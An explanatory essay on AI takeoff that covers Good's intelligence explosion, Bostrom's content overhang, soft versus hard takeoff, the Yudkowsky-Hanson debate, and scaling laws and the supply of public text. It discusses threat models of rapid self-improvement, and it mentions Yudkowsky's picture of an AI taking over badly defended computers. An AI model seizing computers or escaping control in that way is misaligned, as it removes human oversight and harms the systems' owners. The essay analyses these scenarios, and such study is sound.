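# Could a sudden AI takeoff begin from public data, and what do soft takeoff scenarios assume?

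## What a takeoff is and how an AI system learns

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI that roughly matches human abilities to AI that far exceeds them. Researchers disagree about what would drive it and how long it would take, with guesses ranging from minutes to centuries. In one proposed route, which needs no new hardware, a general-purpose system would take in public text, code and images, produce more training data for itself, and improve its own learning methods. Whether this could happen suddenly depends on how such systems learn and which steps have to wait for something outside the computer.

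### Good's argument

The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. People would need to invent only the first machine, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion".

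Good's condition, which later quotations often omit, was that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* quotes the passage with the condition included. In the same passage, Good wrongly forecast that such a machine would more likely than not exist before 2000. He was more accurate in expecting the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", since developers now build neural networks.

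The argument supports the claim that machine capability will rise much better than it supports any claim about how fast. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 50% more capable than itself, the successor manages a 25% improvement, the next one 12.5%, and so on. Every machine in this series designs a better one, but capability never exceeds about 2.4 times its starting level. If each machine instead improves on the last by a steady 50%, ten generations bring a 58-fold gain, but at five years per generation that takes half a century. Predicting an explosion from Good's premises therefore also requires knowing how large the gain is in each round and how long a round takes (the generation time). Most of the later debate is about those two quantities.

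### Soft and hard takeoff

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long a machine takes to go from human level to vastly more capable than all of humanity together. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades to centuries. During the takeoff, the system reaches what Bostrom called the crossover, after which its own work drives most of its further improvement. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one, partly because of a "content overhang", the stock of existing human writing that a newly capable machine might absorb quickly.

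The length of a takeoff determines how people could respond. Over decades, governments can legislate and engineers can test each system before building the next, but if a takeoff lasts only days, people have only the precautions they took beforehand.

"Soft" and "hard" takeoff are simpler terms in wider use. *AI Takeoff*, a reference entry on LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of this debate, defines a soft takeoff as one in which a system with general human-level ability improves itself over years or decades. A hard takeoff, also called a sudden takeoff, takes minutes, days or months. These boundaries differ from Bostrom's. A four-month takeoff is hard and a three-year takeoff is soft on LessWrong's definitions, but both are moderate on his.

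LessWrong gives two reasons why a takeoff might be soft. First, the learning algorithm may demand too much of the available hardware. If testing an improvement means training a new model, and training occupies every available chip for three months, then even a more capable system must wait three months for the result, unless it finds a test that needs less computation. Second, the system may depend on feedback from the real world, which arrives in real time. For example, an AI system that designed a drug would still have to wait two years for the results of a trial that follows patients for two years.

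Public data bear on this second reason because they include feedback that has already arrived, such as the published results of finished trials. A system that learns from these records would have to wait for new feedback only when it needed answers that nobody has recorded yet.

Some researchers prefer to measure takeoff by its effects on the world rather than by the abilities of machines. Ajeya Cotra points out in *Not all short timelines are created equal*, published in Planned Obsolescence, that the usual start and end points, human-level AI and superintelligence, are both hard to define precisely. She proposes counting how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, AI would deliver in each calendar year. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, defined slow takeoff by how quickly the world economy doubles.

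### Fast, accelerating and discontinuous

A takeoff can have a short duration, acceleration, or a jump with no intermediate stage. Any one of these properties can occur without the others, though people tend to discuss them together. On a hypothetical scale, human-level AI scores 1 and the superintelligence at the end of the takeoff scores 1,024, which is ten doublings higher.

A takeoff can be hard because it is short. If the score doubles every month, the takeoff is over in ten months. The rate of growth still never changes, and people can examine a new system each month, with scores of 2, 4, 8 and so on.

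If the first doubling in a takeoff takes ten years and each later one takes a fifth less time than the one before, the tenth takes sixteen months. All ten take about 45 years, so the takeoff is soft even though it accelerates throughout.

In a jump, the score stays at 1 for eight years, and then the next system anyone builds scores 1,024, with no system ever scoring in between.

In the ten-month example, the monthly gain grows from 1 point to 512, which in everyday speech is acceleration. The takeoff debate counts it as ordinary exponential growth because the doubling time stays the same. CeSIA's textbook chapter *Takeoff* reserves a stronger description for growth in which the doubling time itself shrinks, for instance from a year to a month to a week to a day. The 45-year example shows why people link this pattern with suddenness. If the pattern continued, an infinite number of further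 doublings would fit into the next five and a half years. No physical process can do that, so the pattern has to break at some point, but growth could become very fast before it does.

Issawiki's *Continuous takeoff* points out that even a hard takeoff can be drawn as a continuous curve. The difference between a jump and a gradual climb is therefore whether intermediate systems exist long enough for people to study and use them, which can depend on the observer. A company that trains a much stronger model over several months and tests it every week sees a steady climb, but its customers see a jump if it releases only the finished model.

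People who call a takeoff "slow" often mean "without a jump". Issawiki's *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* lists Christiano's slow takeoff as including an intelligence explosion but no discontinuity, whereas the hard takeoff described by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject, has both. The essay *slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* argues that this usage misleads newcomers, since a smooth takeoff may be quicker in calendar time because AI is already speeding up AI development before the end. One commenter there describes a takeoff that is smooth and short but a long way off. Suppose the first AI able to transform the economy takes 3 × 10³³ calculations to train, and superintelligence takes 10³⁴. Reaching the first figure might take decades, but the second is only about three times larger, and developers might reach it within a year just by adding hardware.

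Speed, acceleration and jumps each need different evidence. A test score that climbs from 10% to 90% in a year is evidence of speed. Showing acceleration takes several successive doublings, each taking less time than the last. To show a jump, one needs to know that no intermediate system existed, even inside AI companies.

### How developers make a general-purpose model

Today's leading systems are neural networks, which are very large collections of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes the stages of training.

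Developers first collect a large body of data, most of it from the internet, and clean it by removing duplicates and harmful material. Software then splits the text into tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. In pretraining, the model receives a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. For example, it might give "Celsius" a probability of 20% after "water boils at 100 degrees". If "Celsius" is the next word in the text, the training program adjusts all the model's weights very slightly to raise that probability. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Predicting the next line of a proof or a computer program well takes some mathematics or some programming, and the model learns a good deal of both during training.

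The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a fairly small model pretrained on 7.1 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics and code, all from openly available collections. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports 15.5 trillion tokens for a much larger model, and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used more than 32 trillion for its V4 models in 2026. Instella-MoE is evidence that open data are enough to build a competitive small model. After further training, it averaged 73.2 on a set of reasoning, mathematics, coding and chat tests, against 69.7 to 72.0 for three other small models. Most developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot check whether open data were also enough for the strongest models.

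Pretraining produces a model that continues text, and further training teaches it to carry out tasks. Developers usually begin with worked examples of good answers and then turn to reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and the training program adjusts it to favour those that score well. The score can come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, which suits mathematics and code. If a model writes sixteen versions of a program and three pass the tests, training makes the steps that led to those three more probable. The model needs a problem and a reliable way to mark the answer, but no human solution to copy. DeepSeek trained separate specialist versions of V4 in this way and then merged their skills into a single model by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of others.

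All of this uses compute, the calculation required to train and run a model. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six operations per active weight per token. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights for any one token, so pretraining it on 32 trillion tokens takes roughly 9 × 10²⁴ operations. That would take about 27 days on 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining usually takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Models also use compute when they run, and recent ones use more because developers train them to write out long chains of intermediate reasoning before they answer.

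Training normally stops before people use the model, and the weights then stay fixed. A model can look up a web page during a task and use what it finds, but its weights don't change unless someone later trains it on that page. "Reading the internet" can therefore mean looking up pages for the task at hand, which takes seconds, or learning from them as in pretraining, which requires chips and weeks for another training run.

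### Three ways AI could speed up AI

Good wrote about machines designing machines without separating the program from the equipment it runs on. The research group Forethought does separate them. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops, each with its own delay:

| Loop | What AI improves | Main delay |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Training algorithms, data (including data that AI makes), fine-tuning, ways of using compute at run time | About three months to train a leading new model; much less for fine-tuning |
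| Chip technology | The design of chips and of the processes for making them | Many months to bring a design into factories and produce a stock of chips |
| Chip production | The number of chips, with robots building and running the factories | Years to build new factories |

Only the software loop can run without new hardware. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and its AI finds a training method that gets the same result with half the computation. The company can use the method immediately, which for training purposes is like owning 200,000 chips. If the AI instead designs a chip that is twice as fast, the company has to wait for a factory to make the new chips before it benefits. Every part of the public-data route (absorbing existing material, generating more, and learning better from both) belongs to the software loop.

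Forethought also expects this loop to start first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can observe their own researchers and generate the data needed to automate the research. Chip designers work elsewhere, pass on much of their skill from master to apprentice, and have to test their ideas in physical experiments. But Forethought considers the software loop the least likely to sustain accelerating progress by itself. Its rough estimates of that chance, which leave out obstacles such as regulation, are about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production.

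The delays put some limit on how sudden a takeoff could be. If a takeoff required ten rounds of improvement, and each round meant training a new model for three months, it would last two and a half years and count as soft. To finish in ten days, each round would have to take one day instead of about ninety. That might happen if most of the gains came from fine-tuning, or if the AI found much quicker ways to train. Far fewer than ten rounds might also be enough. Nobody knows how much a single round would add, and we can't work it out from Good's argument.

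The main camps disagree about which feedback loops a takeoff needs. In the fast view that Planned Obsolescence describes, a software loop is enough, and vastly superhuman systems follow within months of AI fully automating AI research, while physical technology outside the data centres hardly changes. In the slow view, AI improves AI at an accelerating rate only once machines also do the physical work this depends on, including making the chips, so the process takes years.

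## A machine that reaches human level and then reads everything

A system that could improve just by reading would not have to wait for a new chip or even a new design. The best-known case is in *The kinetics of an intelligence explosion*, the fourth chapter of *Superintelligence*, where Bostrom imagined a machine that learns to read late in its development and then catches up on several centuries of human writing within weeks.

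### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's analysis starts from a ratio:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into making a system more intelligent. Both engineers and the system itself can supply it. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose, in invented units, that a team puts in 100 units of effort a month and each extra point of intelligence takes 50 units. The system gains two points a month. It gains four if the team doubles its effort, or if someone finds improvements that take half as much effort, and eight if both happen.

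Bostrom called the equation "merely qualitative" because none of its terms has agreed units. *Superintelligence 6* notes that it is also true by definition. Recalcitrance means the effort that a given gain requires, so the equation fits a takeoff of any length. To predict a fast takeoff, Bostrom needed separate reasons to expect effort to rise or recalcitrance to fall.

He expected effort to rise because a promising system attracts money and researchers, and because after the crossover the system does most of the work itself, so its effort grows with its intelligence. If recalcitrance then stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, with a fixed doubling time. This can still produce a very fast takeoff if the doubling time is short enough. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence doubles, intelligence rises by the same amount every month. If recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence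 doubles, each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

Whether recalcitrance would fall depends on what is being improved. Bostrom considered algorithms, content and hardware, and found algorithms hard to judge. If a single missing insight had held a project back, finding it might take the system from below human level to far above it. Progress might also stay hidden. He described a system with two parts, one that uses specialised tricks and one that reasons generally. As long as the tricks give better answers, improvements to the general reasoner don't change the output. Once the reasoner overtakes them, the whole system improves at the reasoner's pace. One commenter in *Superintelligence 6* objected that people could overestimate recalcitrance in this case, but that this is no reason to think it is actually low.

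Hardware looked easier to add, at least for a cheap system. Bostrom estimated that a program that first ran on a personal computer could run on thousands of times more hardware for a million dollars. The same increase would cost far more for a program that already needed a supercomputer.

He used "content" to mean everything in the software apart from its core algorithms, such as stored perceptions, libraries of specialised skills and collections of facts. He admitted that the boundary is blurred in many systems. It is especially blurred in a neural network, where the same weights hold both what the model knows and how it reasons. But the distinction matters to his argument because people have already produced an enormous amount of content, which a machine could copy using almost no resources.

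### A ten-year-old's understanding at machine speed

Bostrom's example starts from TextRunner, a University of Washington program that extracted simple facts from 500 million web pages without understanding them as a person would. He imagined a much later successor that reads about as fast but understands as much as a ten-year-old child. It would think faster and remember more than an adult but have much less knowledge. Bostrom supposed that these differences might roughly balance, giving the machine about human-level general problem-solving ability.

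In Bostrom's scenario, the machine then reads and masters everything in the Library of Congress "within a few weeks". It now knows far more than any person and still thinks much faster, and he concluded that it would be at least weakly superintelligent. If the library held 20 million books and the machine took three weeks, it would read about eleven books a second.

In this scenario, the machine's recalcitrance is low because the material it can learn from already exists, so it can improve without better algorithms or more hardware. This material is the content overhang, which Bostrom thought might offer gains of several orders of magnitude once a machine reached human level.

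The scenario depends on four conditions:

- The machine becomes able to understand text abruptly, or at least late, when it is already close to human level.
- It has not already absorbed the material by then.
- It can remember what it reads and find it again when a problem calls for it.
- What it lacks is something that people have written down.

Bostrom wrote that the overhang depends on an AI reaching human level without earlier access to the material or without having been able to digest it. He added that there is little point in reading a whole library if you forget what you read. He expected AI systems to have enough memory, but worried about whole brain emulations, which are detailed computer copies of particular human brains and would inherit some of their forgetfulness.

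Bostrom's human baseline is an adult who already has the information sources and technology of a developed country, so the machine is competing with someone who can look things up. Its advantage has to come from having everything it has read in mind at once. Yudkowsky's post *Hard Takeoff* (2008) argues for such an advantage, though in terms of the size of minds. A thousand scientists who have between them read every paper in a field have to share what they know through conversation, while a single scientist who had read all the papers could notice directly that a result in one explains a puzzle in another.

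Even if all this works, the machine's abilities would rise fast but soon level off. A machine that has read a quarter of the library is an intermediate stage, although people would have only a few days to study it. Once the machine has read everything, new content becomes harder to get, because someone has to run the experiment or work out the theory. Bostrom claimed that the reading itself would produce only weak superintelligence. To go further, the machine would have to use what it had learned to improve itself, and that means reaching the crossover.

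The crossover may be a long way off even for a very useful machine. *Superintelligence 6* illustrates this with Google. If Google made its search engine 10% faster to use, its own engineers would save time too. But if they spend about 0.5% of their working time searching, they would save only 0.05% of it, and their next improvement would arrive only 1.0005 times as fast. A machine that has read every paper on AI might help its engineers much more than that, and whether its reading starts a takeoff depends on how much more.

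### Earlier plans for machines that learn by reading

The hope that a machine would learn quickly once it could read is older than Bostrom's book. Douglas Lenat, an American AI researcher, built EURISKO, a program that discovered new rules of thumb and used them to search for more. He concluded from this work that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand as logical statements.

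*On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) set out the theory behind the plan. Lenat and Feigenbaum's Knowledge Principle was that a program must know a great deal about its world to perform a complex task well. They added that to behave intelligently in unexpected situations, it must also be able to fall back on more general knowledge and draw analogies with distant subjects. They thought there were thresholds of knowledge, and that a system that crossed one would change qualitatively.

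Reading might need prior knowledge. In "The nurse took the thermometer out of the child's mouth and read it", "it" is clear only to someone who knows that thermometers display numbers and mouths do not. Lenat planned for people to type in such facts until Cyc had enough of them to ask questions and read for itself, after which it could collect the rest without their help. In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat called the lack of a knowledge base like Cyc's the "major bottleneck" in getting machines to acquire knowledge automatically. Lenat (1995) dismissed going straight to machine learning or language understanding as "free-lunch tactics".

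In this theory, takeoff through reading is sudden because a machine above the threshold can add facts with almost no human labour, whereas below it every fact takes human work. But Cyc has never reached the point where reading took over. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of predictions about AI, says that Cyc's company now reports 25 million logical statements, and judges Cyc's abilities far weaker than those of language models. Cyc's failure to reach that point might mean that the threshold is higher than Lenat thought, or that hand-written statements are the wrong kind of knowledge to start from.

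Other researchers built programs to extract facts from web pages. TextRunner looked for phrases that linked two things, such as "Edison invented the phonograph", and stored the two names and the relation between them. A team at Carnegie Mellon University built the Never-Ending Language Learner, or NELL, which ran around the clock from the beginning of 2010. The team gave it a few hundred categories and relations, such as cities, companies and sports teams, with a handful of examples of each. NELL searched web pages for wording that often appeared around the examples, used that wording to find more examples, and then used those to find more wording.

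In its first 67 days, NELL collected about 242,000 beliefs. The team checked samples and estimated that 90% of the beliefs from the first third of its passes over the data were correct, compared with 71% from the middle third and 57% from the last. Mistakes led to more mistakes. For example, NELL had correctly classified many cakes and biscuits as baked goods, but it added internet cookies to the category after reading about people deleting them. It then treated a sentence about deleting files as evidence that files were baked goods.

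NELL supports Bostrom's example in one respect: fast reading with little understanding leads to errors, so a machine that could understand what it read would gain a great deal. But NELL also counts against the idea that the library would still be unread when such a machine arrived. Researchers were already having their systems read hundreds of millions of pages when those systems understood almost nothing.

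### Is ability mostly knowledge or mostly design?

How much a machine would gain from reading depends partly on where intelligence comes from. Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist who had worked in AI research, argued about this on their shared blog, *Overcoming Bias*, in 2008. Yudkowsky expected an AI to improve its own design and pass the rest of the world within weeks or even hours. Participants in the debate call this "foom".

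Hanson's post *I Heart Cyc* (2008) defended Lenat's view that researchers overrate architecture, the basic design of a thinking system. Hanson wrote that clever redesigns are less likely to cause an explosion if knowing a lot matters as much as Lenat believed. He also thought other serious AI projects would want to import Cyc's knowledge, since no other source was as large or as well integrated.

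Yudkowsky replied that most of Cyc's knowledge was fake. He proposed replacing every English name inside an AI with a meaningless code and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue, the chess computer, would play as before. Cyc would be left with statements such as "G17 stands in relation G18 to G19", and apart from some simple mathematics, nothing in the program would connect them to the world. He added that you can train a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris", "is capital of" and "France", but you can't explain to it that Paris is the capital of France. He thought a chimpanzee's brain was already far more sophisticated than Cyc.

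Hanson answered that conversation is a kind of action, and that swapping every word for a random code would also ruin a person's ability to converse, so the swap was a poor test of knowledge. He added that computers do many things that nobody can train a chimpanzee to do, and that answering encyclopedia questions might be a good ability to start from.

Yudkowsky and Hanson discussed chimpanzees again when they debated in person in 2011. Yudkowsky took human dominance over chimpanzees as a sign that a better brain design brings enormous gains. Hanson's summary, *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), attributes the decisive human advantage to content, the knowledge that humans accumulated. Early humans had language and free hands, so they could pass on what they learned, and over many generations their shared knowledge grew until chimpanzees could not compete.

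It might seem to follow that content favours a sudden takeoff. If knowledge is what counts, and the knowledge is sitting in a library, a fast reader should become powerful very quickly. Hanson did not draw that conclusion because he thought knowledge was slow to acquire and useful to everyone who acquired it. For a newcomer to get ahead of the whole world, it would need a design so good that it could start out knowing almost nothing and know more than everyone else a few weeks later. He thought such designs were very unlikely. Veteran AI researchers had told him that new architectures were mostly rearrangements of old ones, and he believed that most successes came when hardware got cheap enough to run old methods harder. (His wider case for gradual change rests on economic history.)

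Bostrom's scenario combines parts of both positions. The machine must have a design that lets it understand what it reads, and most of its gains must then come from the reading. Yudkowsky put little weight on reading. When he wrote in *Hard Takeoff* about an AI "eating the Internet", he meant that it would take over badly defended computers and run on them. He came closer to Bostrom when he mentioned, in a single sentence, that people may be using their existing experimental data inefficiently. If so, there might be an overhang even in material that everyone has read.

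Language models have since settled part of the dispute. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* says Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, since no leading system needed its knowledge, but that Hanson was more right about computing power and sharing. Yudkowsky had expected AI systems to differ so much in design that they could hardly exchange what they had learned. Instead, most of the field converged on one design, the transformer, and developers routinely adapt a network trained for one purpose to another. A commenter on the review doubts that Hanson deserves the credit, because they read him as saying that intelligence required a great deal of custom engineering for different skills, in which case a method that mostly adds computing power should have failed.

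I'd be misleading to call either man the winner on the point that matters here.

### Why had it not already read the internet?

Katja Grace, who ran the 2014 reading group on Bostrom's book, raised the most damaging objection to his example. In *Superintelligence 6*, she asked why anyone would have a human-level machine that reads extremely fast but has not already read most of the internet. The machine would have had to learn to read, presumably by practising on whatever text there was while it was still a worse reader. She argued similarly that if extra computers are cheap and helpful, a project will probably have bought them before its system reaches human level.

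The objection is that Bostrom's overhang is large only if developers leave an easy source of improvement untouched for years and then exploit it all at once. Competing developers have a strong incentive to use it as soon as it helps at all.

The machine's level of understanding is another problem for the example. A ten-year-old can read the words in a graduate physics textbook but will not follow the argument. To master the whole library, the machine must understand more as it reads, with easy books preparing it for harder ones. But if reading improves the understanding of a machine at a ten-year-old's level, it would probably do something similar for a machine at a seven-year-old's level or lower. The developers would then have started the machine on the library much earlier.

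One reply in the reading group was that the ability to use text might arrive all at once. Perhaps machines below human level can't read, and the right algorithm is so unlike its predecessors that nothing works until someone finds it. Lenat's thresholds would be one way to explain such a jump. The commenter who offered this reply also saw that it leaves the leap in reading ability unexplained. A content overhang can make an existing jump bigger, but it doesn't explain what causes the jump.

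A second reply was that a human-level machine could earn or steal resources it previously lacked. This would help it get hardware and perhaps private archives, but not much more public text, which even a small project can obtain. The commenter thought the point hardly applied to a large government project with ample resources from the start.

Another participant in the reading group defended Bostrom's conclusion without relying on unread text. The argument assumes a machine that already has a huge memory and great speed, and is limited only by the quality of its reasoning. When its reasoning reaches human quality, the machine as a whole is already beyond human ability, regardless of when it did its reading. This may well be right, but it is a different scenario, because the reading happened long before and the speed of the change depends on how quickly reasoning improves.

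### What language models did instead

Language models turned out much as Grace expected. Pretraining starts with a network that has random weights and understands nothing. The network learns to read by training on text, including a large share of the public web. By the time a language model could discuss a book sensibly, it had trained on more text than a person could read in many lifetimes.

Understanding improved over several generations of these systems. On a test called CoQA, in which a system reads a passage and answers a series of questions about it, people score about 89. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, scored 55, and GPT-3 scored 81.5 a year later, both without training on the test's own examples. GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2 and had trained on far more text, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from reading more and how much from size. Still,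 weak readers improved in public while they were well below human level at most other things, contrary to what Bostrom's example would suggest.

Someone who doubts that change will be gradual could fairly point to the quick jump from 55 to 81.5 in a year. But both systems had been trained on a great deal of text before anyone tested them, and neither was a near-human system encountering human writing for the first time.

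Early language models also differed from Bostrom's machine, which has fairly good understanding but little knowledge. They held an enormous number of facts and reasoned poorly with them. This fits the defence in which speed and memory come first and reasoning catches up, but it leaves much less for a first reading of the internet to add.

### Records and experience

A future machine that reached human level and only then read everything might still lack what people have not written down. One commenter in *Superintelligence 6* argued that fast reading gives only theoretical knowledge, and that real learning comes from practice, setbacks and thinking about what went wrong.

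Part of the difficulty is that records show what happened under other people's choices. Suppose a hospital's files show that patients who took a certain drug died more often. The drug may be harmful, or doctors may have given it mainly to patients who were already very ill. If nobody recorded how ill the patients were, rereading the files can't separate the two explanations, but a trial that assigns the drug at random can. Published trials help only with questions that someone has already tested.

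A learner also needs to learn about its own mistakes. A large collection of chess games shows which errors human players tend to make, but a new chess program will make different ones, which it discovers by playing. AI developers address this need by following pretraining with reinforcement learning.

Learning by doing can still be fast. A program can try out a piece of code in seconds and play thousands of games of chess in the time a person needs for one. Clinical trials and factory construction take much longer. The need for practice therefore slows some kinds of learning far more than others, and the objection weakens Bostrom's claim most for the practical subjects where books record the least.

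### Which versions survive

The scenario as Bostrom wrote it does not fit systems built like today's leading ones. They can't reach human level and then read the internet for the first time, because their training begins with text. They could still learn from new or private material, but most of the public text from before their training was available from the start.

The original version remains possible for a machine that reaches human level by another route. The clearest case is an emulation, a copy of a human brain, which would begin with an adult's understanding but would have read only what its original had read. If it ran a thousand times faster than a person, it could do almost three years of study in a day. The memory problem that Bostrom raised would then become the main limit, and engineers might have to alter the emulation before it could retain a whole library. A new kind of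 AI that learned mainly from simulated worlds could also reach human level before reading much, but only if its designers held off using text until then or found that text did not help.

The capabilities of a system already trained on a great deal of text could also rise quickly if a change in training made it much better at reasoning with that information. For example, a model might have trained on two papers that together solve a problem and never connected them. An improved version that routinely made such connections might quickly produce many new results from the same text. The speed of the rise would depend on the improvement in reasoning, and developers would see that improvement in any intermediate versions they tested.

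In the scenario most relevant to public data, a later algorithm gets more out of the same text. Bostrom's condition allows for this, since he counted material that a system has had access to but could not digest. A language model needs vastly more text than a person does to learn a language, which suggests that current methods fail to extract much of the text's value. If a better method required pretraining from scratch, a run the size of DeepSeek's V4 would take about 27 days on 10,000 fast chips, roughly as long as Bostrom's machine takes to read the Library of Congress. A gain from one such run would be quick enough to form part of a hard takeoff. The size of the gain would depend on how much the earlier models missed.

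## What public data provides, how much there is and who may use it

Developers can roughly forecast how much a language model will gain from more text, because its errors shrink along a regular curve as the training data grow. They can use the same curve to estimate roughly how much the public web text not yet used for training could still improve the model.

### What more text adds

Hoffmann and colleagues, then at the AI company DeepMind, published the best-known version of this curve in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models, varying the number of weights and the amount of text, and fitted a formula to the results:

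L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite text, since nobody can predict every next word. The second term is the loss added by having a finite model, and the third is the loss added by finite text. The researchers estimated the constants A, B, α and β from their training runs.

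The paper gave β as 0.28. Using ten times as much text divides the third term by 10^0.28, or about 1.9, which leaves 52.5% of it. Another tenfold increase leaves 27.5% of the original term. Each step removes a little under half of what remains and needs ten times as much text as the step before.

That value of β was too low. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the training runs from the coloured dots in one of the original charts and fitted the formula again. They got a β of about 0.366, at which ten times more text reduces the data term to 43% of its previous value. Hoffmann's team had rounded β too coarsely, and their fitting program had stopped before it found the best values. Their fit implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per weight. The new fit gives about 20, which agrees with the other two methods Hoffmann's team used and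 with their own model, Chinchilla.

Later work broadly supports Chinchilla's findings. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed its advice on how to divide compute between model size and data. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula. On one large set of runs, that formula had less than half of Chinchilla's error when predicting the results of training on more data.

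With the corrected constants, the gains from more text look small when measured as loss. For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens of text, the formula gives a loss of about 1.97, of which 1.82 can't be removed by any amount of data. Ten times more text lowers the loss to about 1.93, which means the model gives the correct next token a probability about 4% higher on average.

Training on more text also takes more compute. Compute rises in proportion to weights times tokens, so training the same model on ten times more text takes ten times longer on the same hardware. The 27-day run estimated earlier for DeepSeek's V4 would take nine months. Hoffmann's team recommended enlarging the model in proportion to the data, which would multiply the compute by a hundred. A developer with a fixed number of chips therefore gains less from a large stock of unused text than Bostrom's picture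 of a library suggests.

### Why skills improve unevenly

A small fall in loss can accompany a large change in what a model can do, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text and only a few tokens depend on any particular skill. Suppose a calculation has 20 steps and one slip ruins the answer. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 12% of the calculations. At 95% it completes 36%, and at 99% it completes 82%. Someone who tested only the 90% and 99% models might report a sudden new ability, though accuracy on each step had risen steadily.

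Gains also depend on which text a developer adds. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compared ways of choosing documents from one large web collection, fitting a separate curve to each of several tests. It found that models do better at a task when the developer picks text that resembles it. For example, adding a million pages of sports news would probably do little to improve a model's chemistry.

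Model size also matters more for some skills than for others. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's technical report, describes a model with 284 billion weights trained on 32 trillion tokens of text and another with 1.6 trillion weights trained on 33 trillion. The smaller model does worse on factual knowledge, but it comes close to the larger one on reasoning tests if it is given more time for reasoning.

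So a jump in a test score is weak evidence that the underlying system improved suddenly, and a smooth loss curve does little to rule out an individual skill appearing quickly.

### How much text there is

Most discussions of the supply of text go back to *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, heavily revised in 2024). *Will we run out of data?* estimates that Google's index contains about 250 billion pages. At 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, that is roughly 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for uncertainty in each of these numbers gives a median of 510 trillion, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that most open datasets draw on, holds about 130 trillion tokens.

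Villalobos and colleagues estimated that developers could train on only 10% to 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without losing much performance. They then adjusted the figure upwards because developers can usefully train a model on the same text more than once. *Will we run out of data?*, a summary by Epoch AI, the research group behind the paper, puts the adjusted total at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

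The estimate of about 300 trillion tokens of useful public human text includes repeated readings of the same text. If a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens is usable, there are about 100 trillion distinct tokens, and reading each three times gives about 300 trillion. The figure is often misread as a count of distinct tokens, as in willdepue's *A Stargate for Data*.

Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024) gave a lower estimate. It suggested that a developer could collect perhaps 40 to 90 trillion tokens of English by using more of the web and some sources that are harder to reach, and judged that training sets of 15 trillion tokens were already within a factor of ten of all high-quality public text. It estimated that there is far more private text, with 1,200 trillion tokens in stored email and 650 trillion in stored instant messages. Villalobos and colleagues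 thought developers were unlikely to use much private text, because doing so would gravely violate people's privacy and because rival companies hold different parts of it. Even using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half.

The forecast of a shortage compares two growth rates. The stock of text was growing by 0% to 10% a year, while the largest training sets were growing about 2.4-fold a year. If both trends continued, a single training run would use the whole effective stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. This would happen sooner if developers trained smaller models on more text than the formula gives, which many do because small models are cheaper to run.

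Estimates like these can change a lot when researchers learn more about training. The 2022 version of the paper forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2024. According to Epoch AI, the date moved later because well-filtered web pages proved as useful as books and papers, which multiplied the estimate of good text by five, and because training on the same text repeatedly did little harm, which multiplied it by another two to five.

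Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write that the supply of internet data is on course to grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of AI progress after 2028. They base this on the 2024 estimate by Villalobos and colleagues, though people may take it for a new finding because Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic are among the co-authors. They add that recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on other kinds of data.

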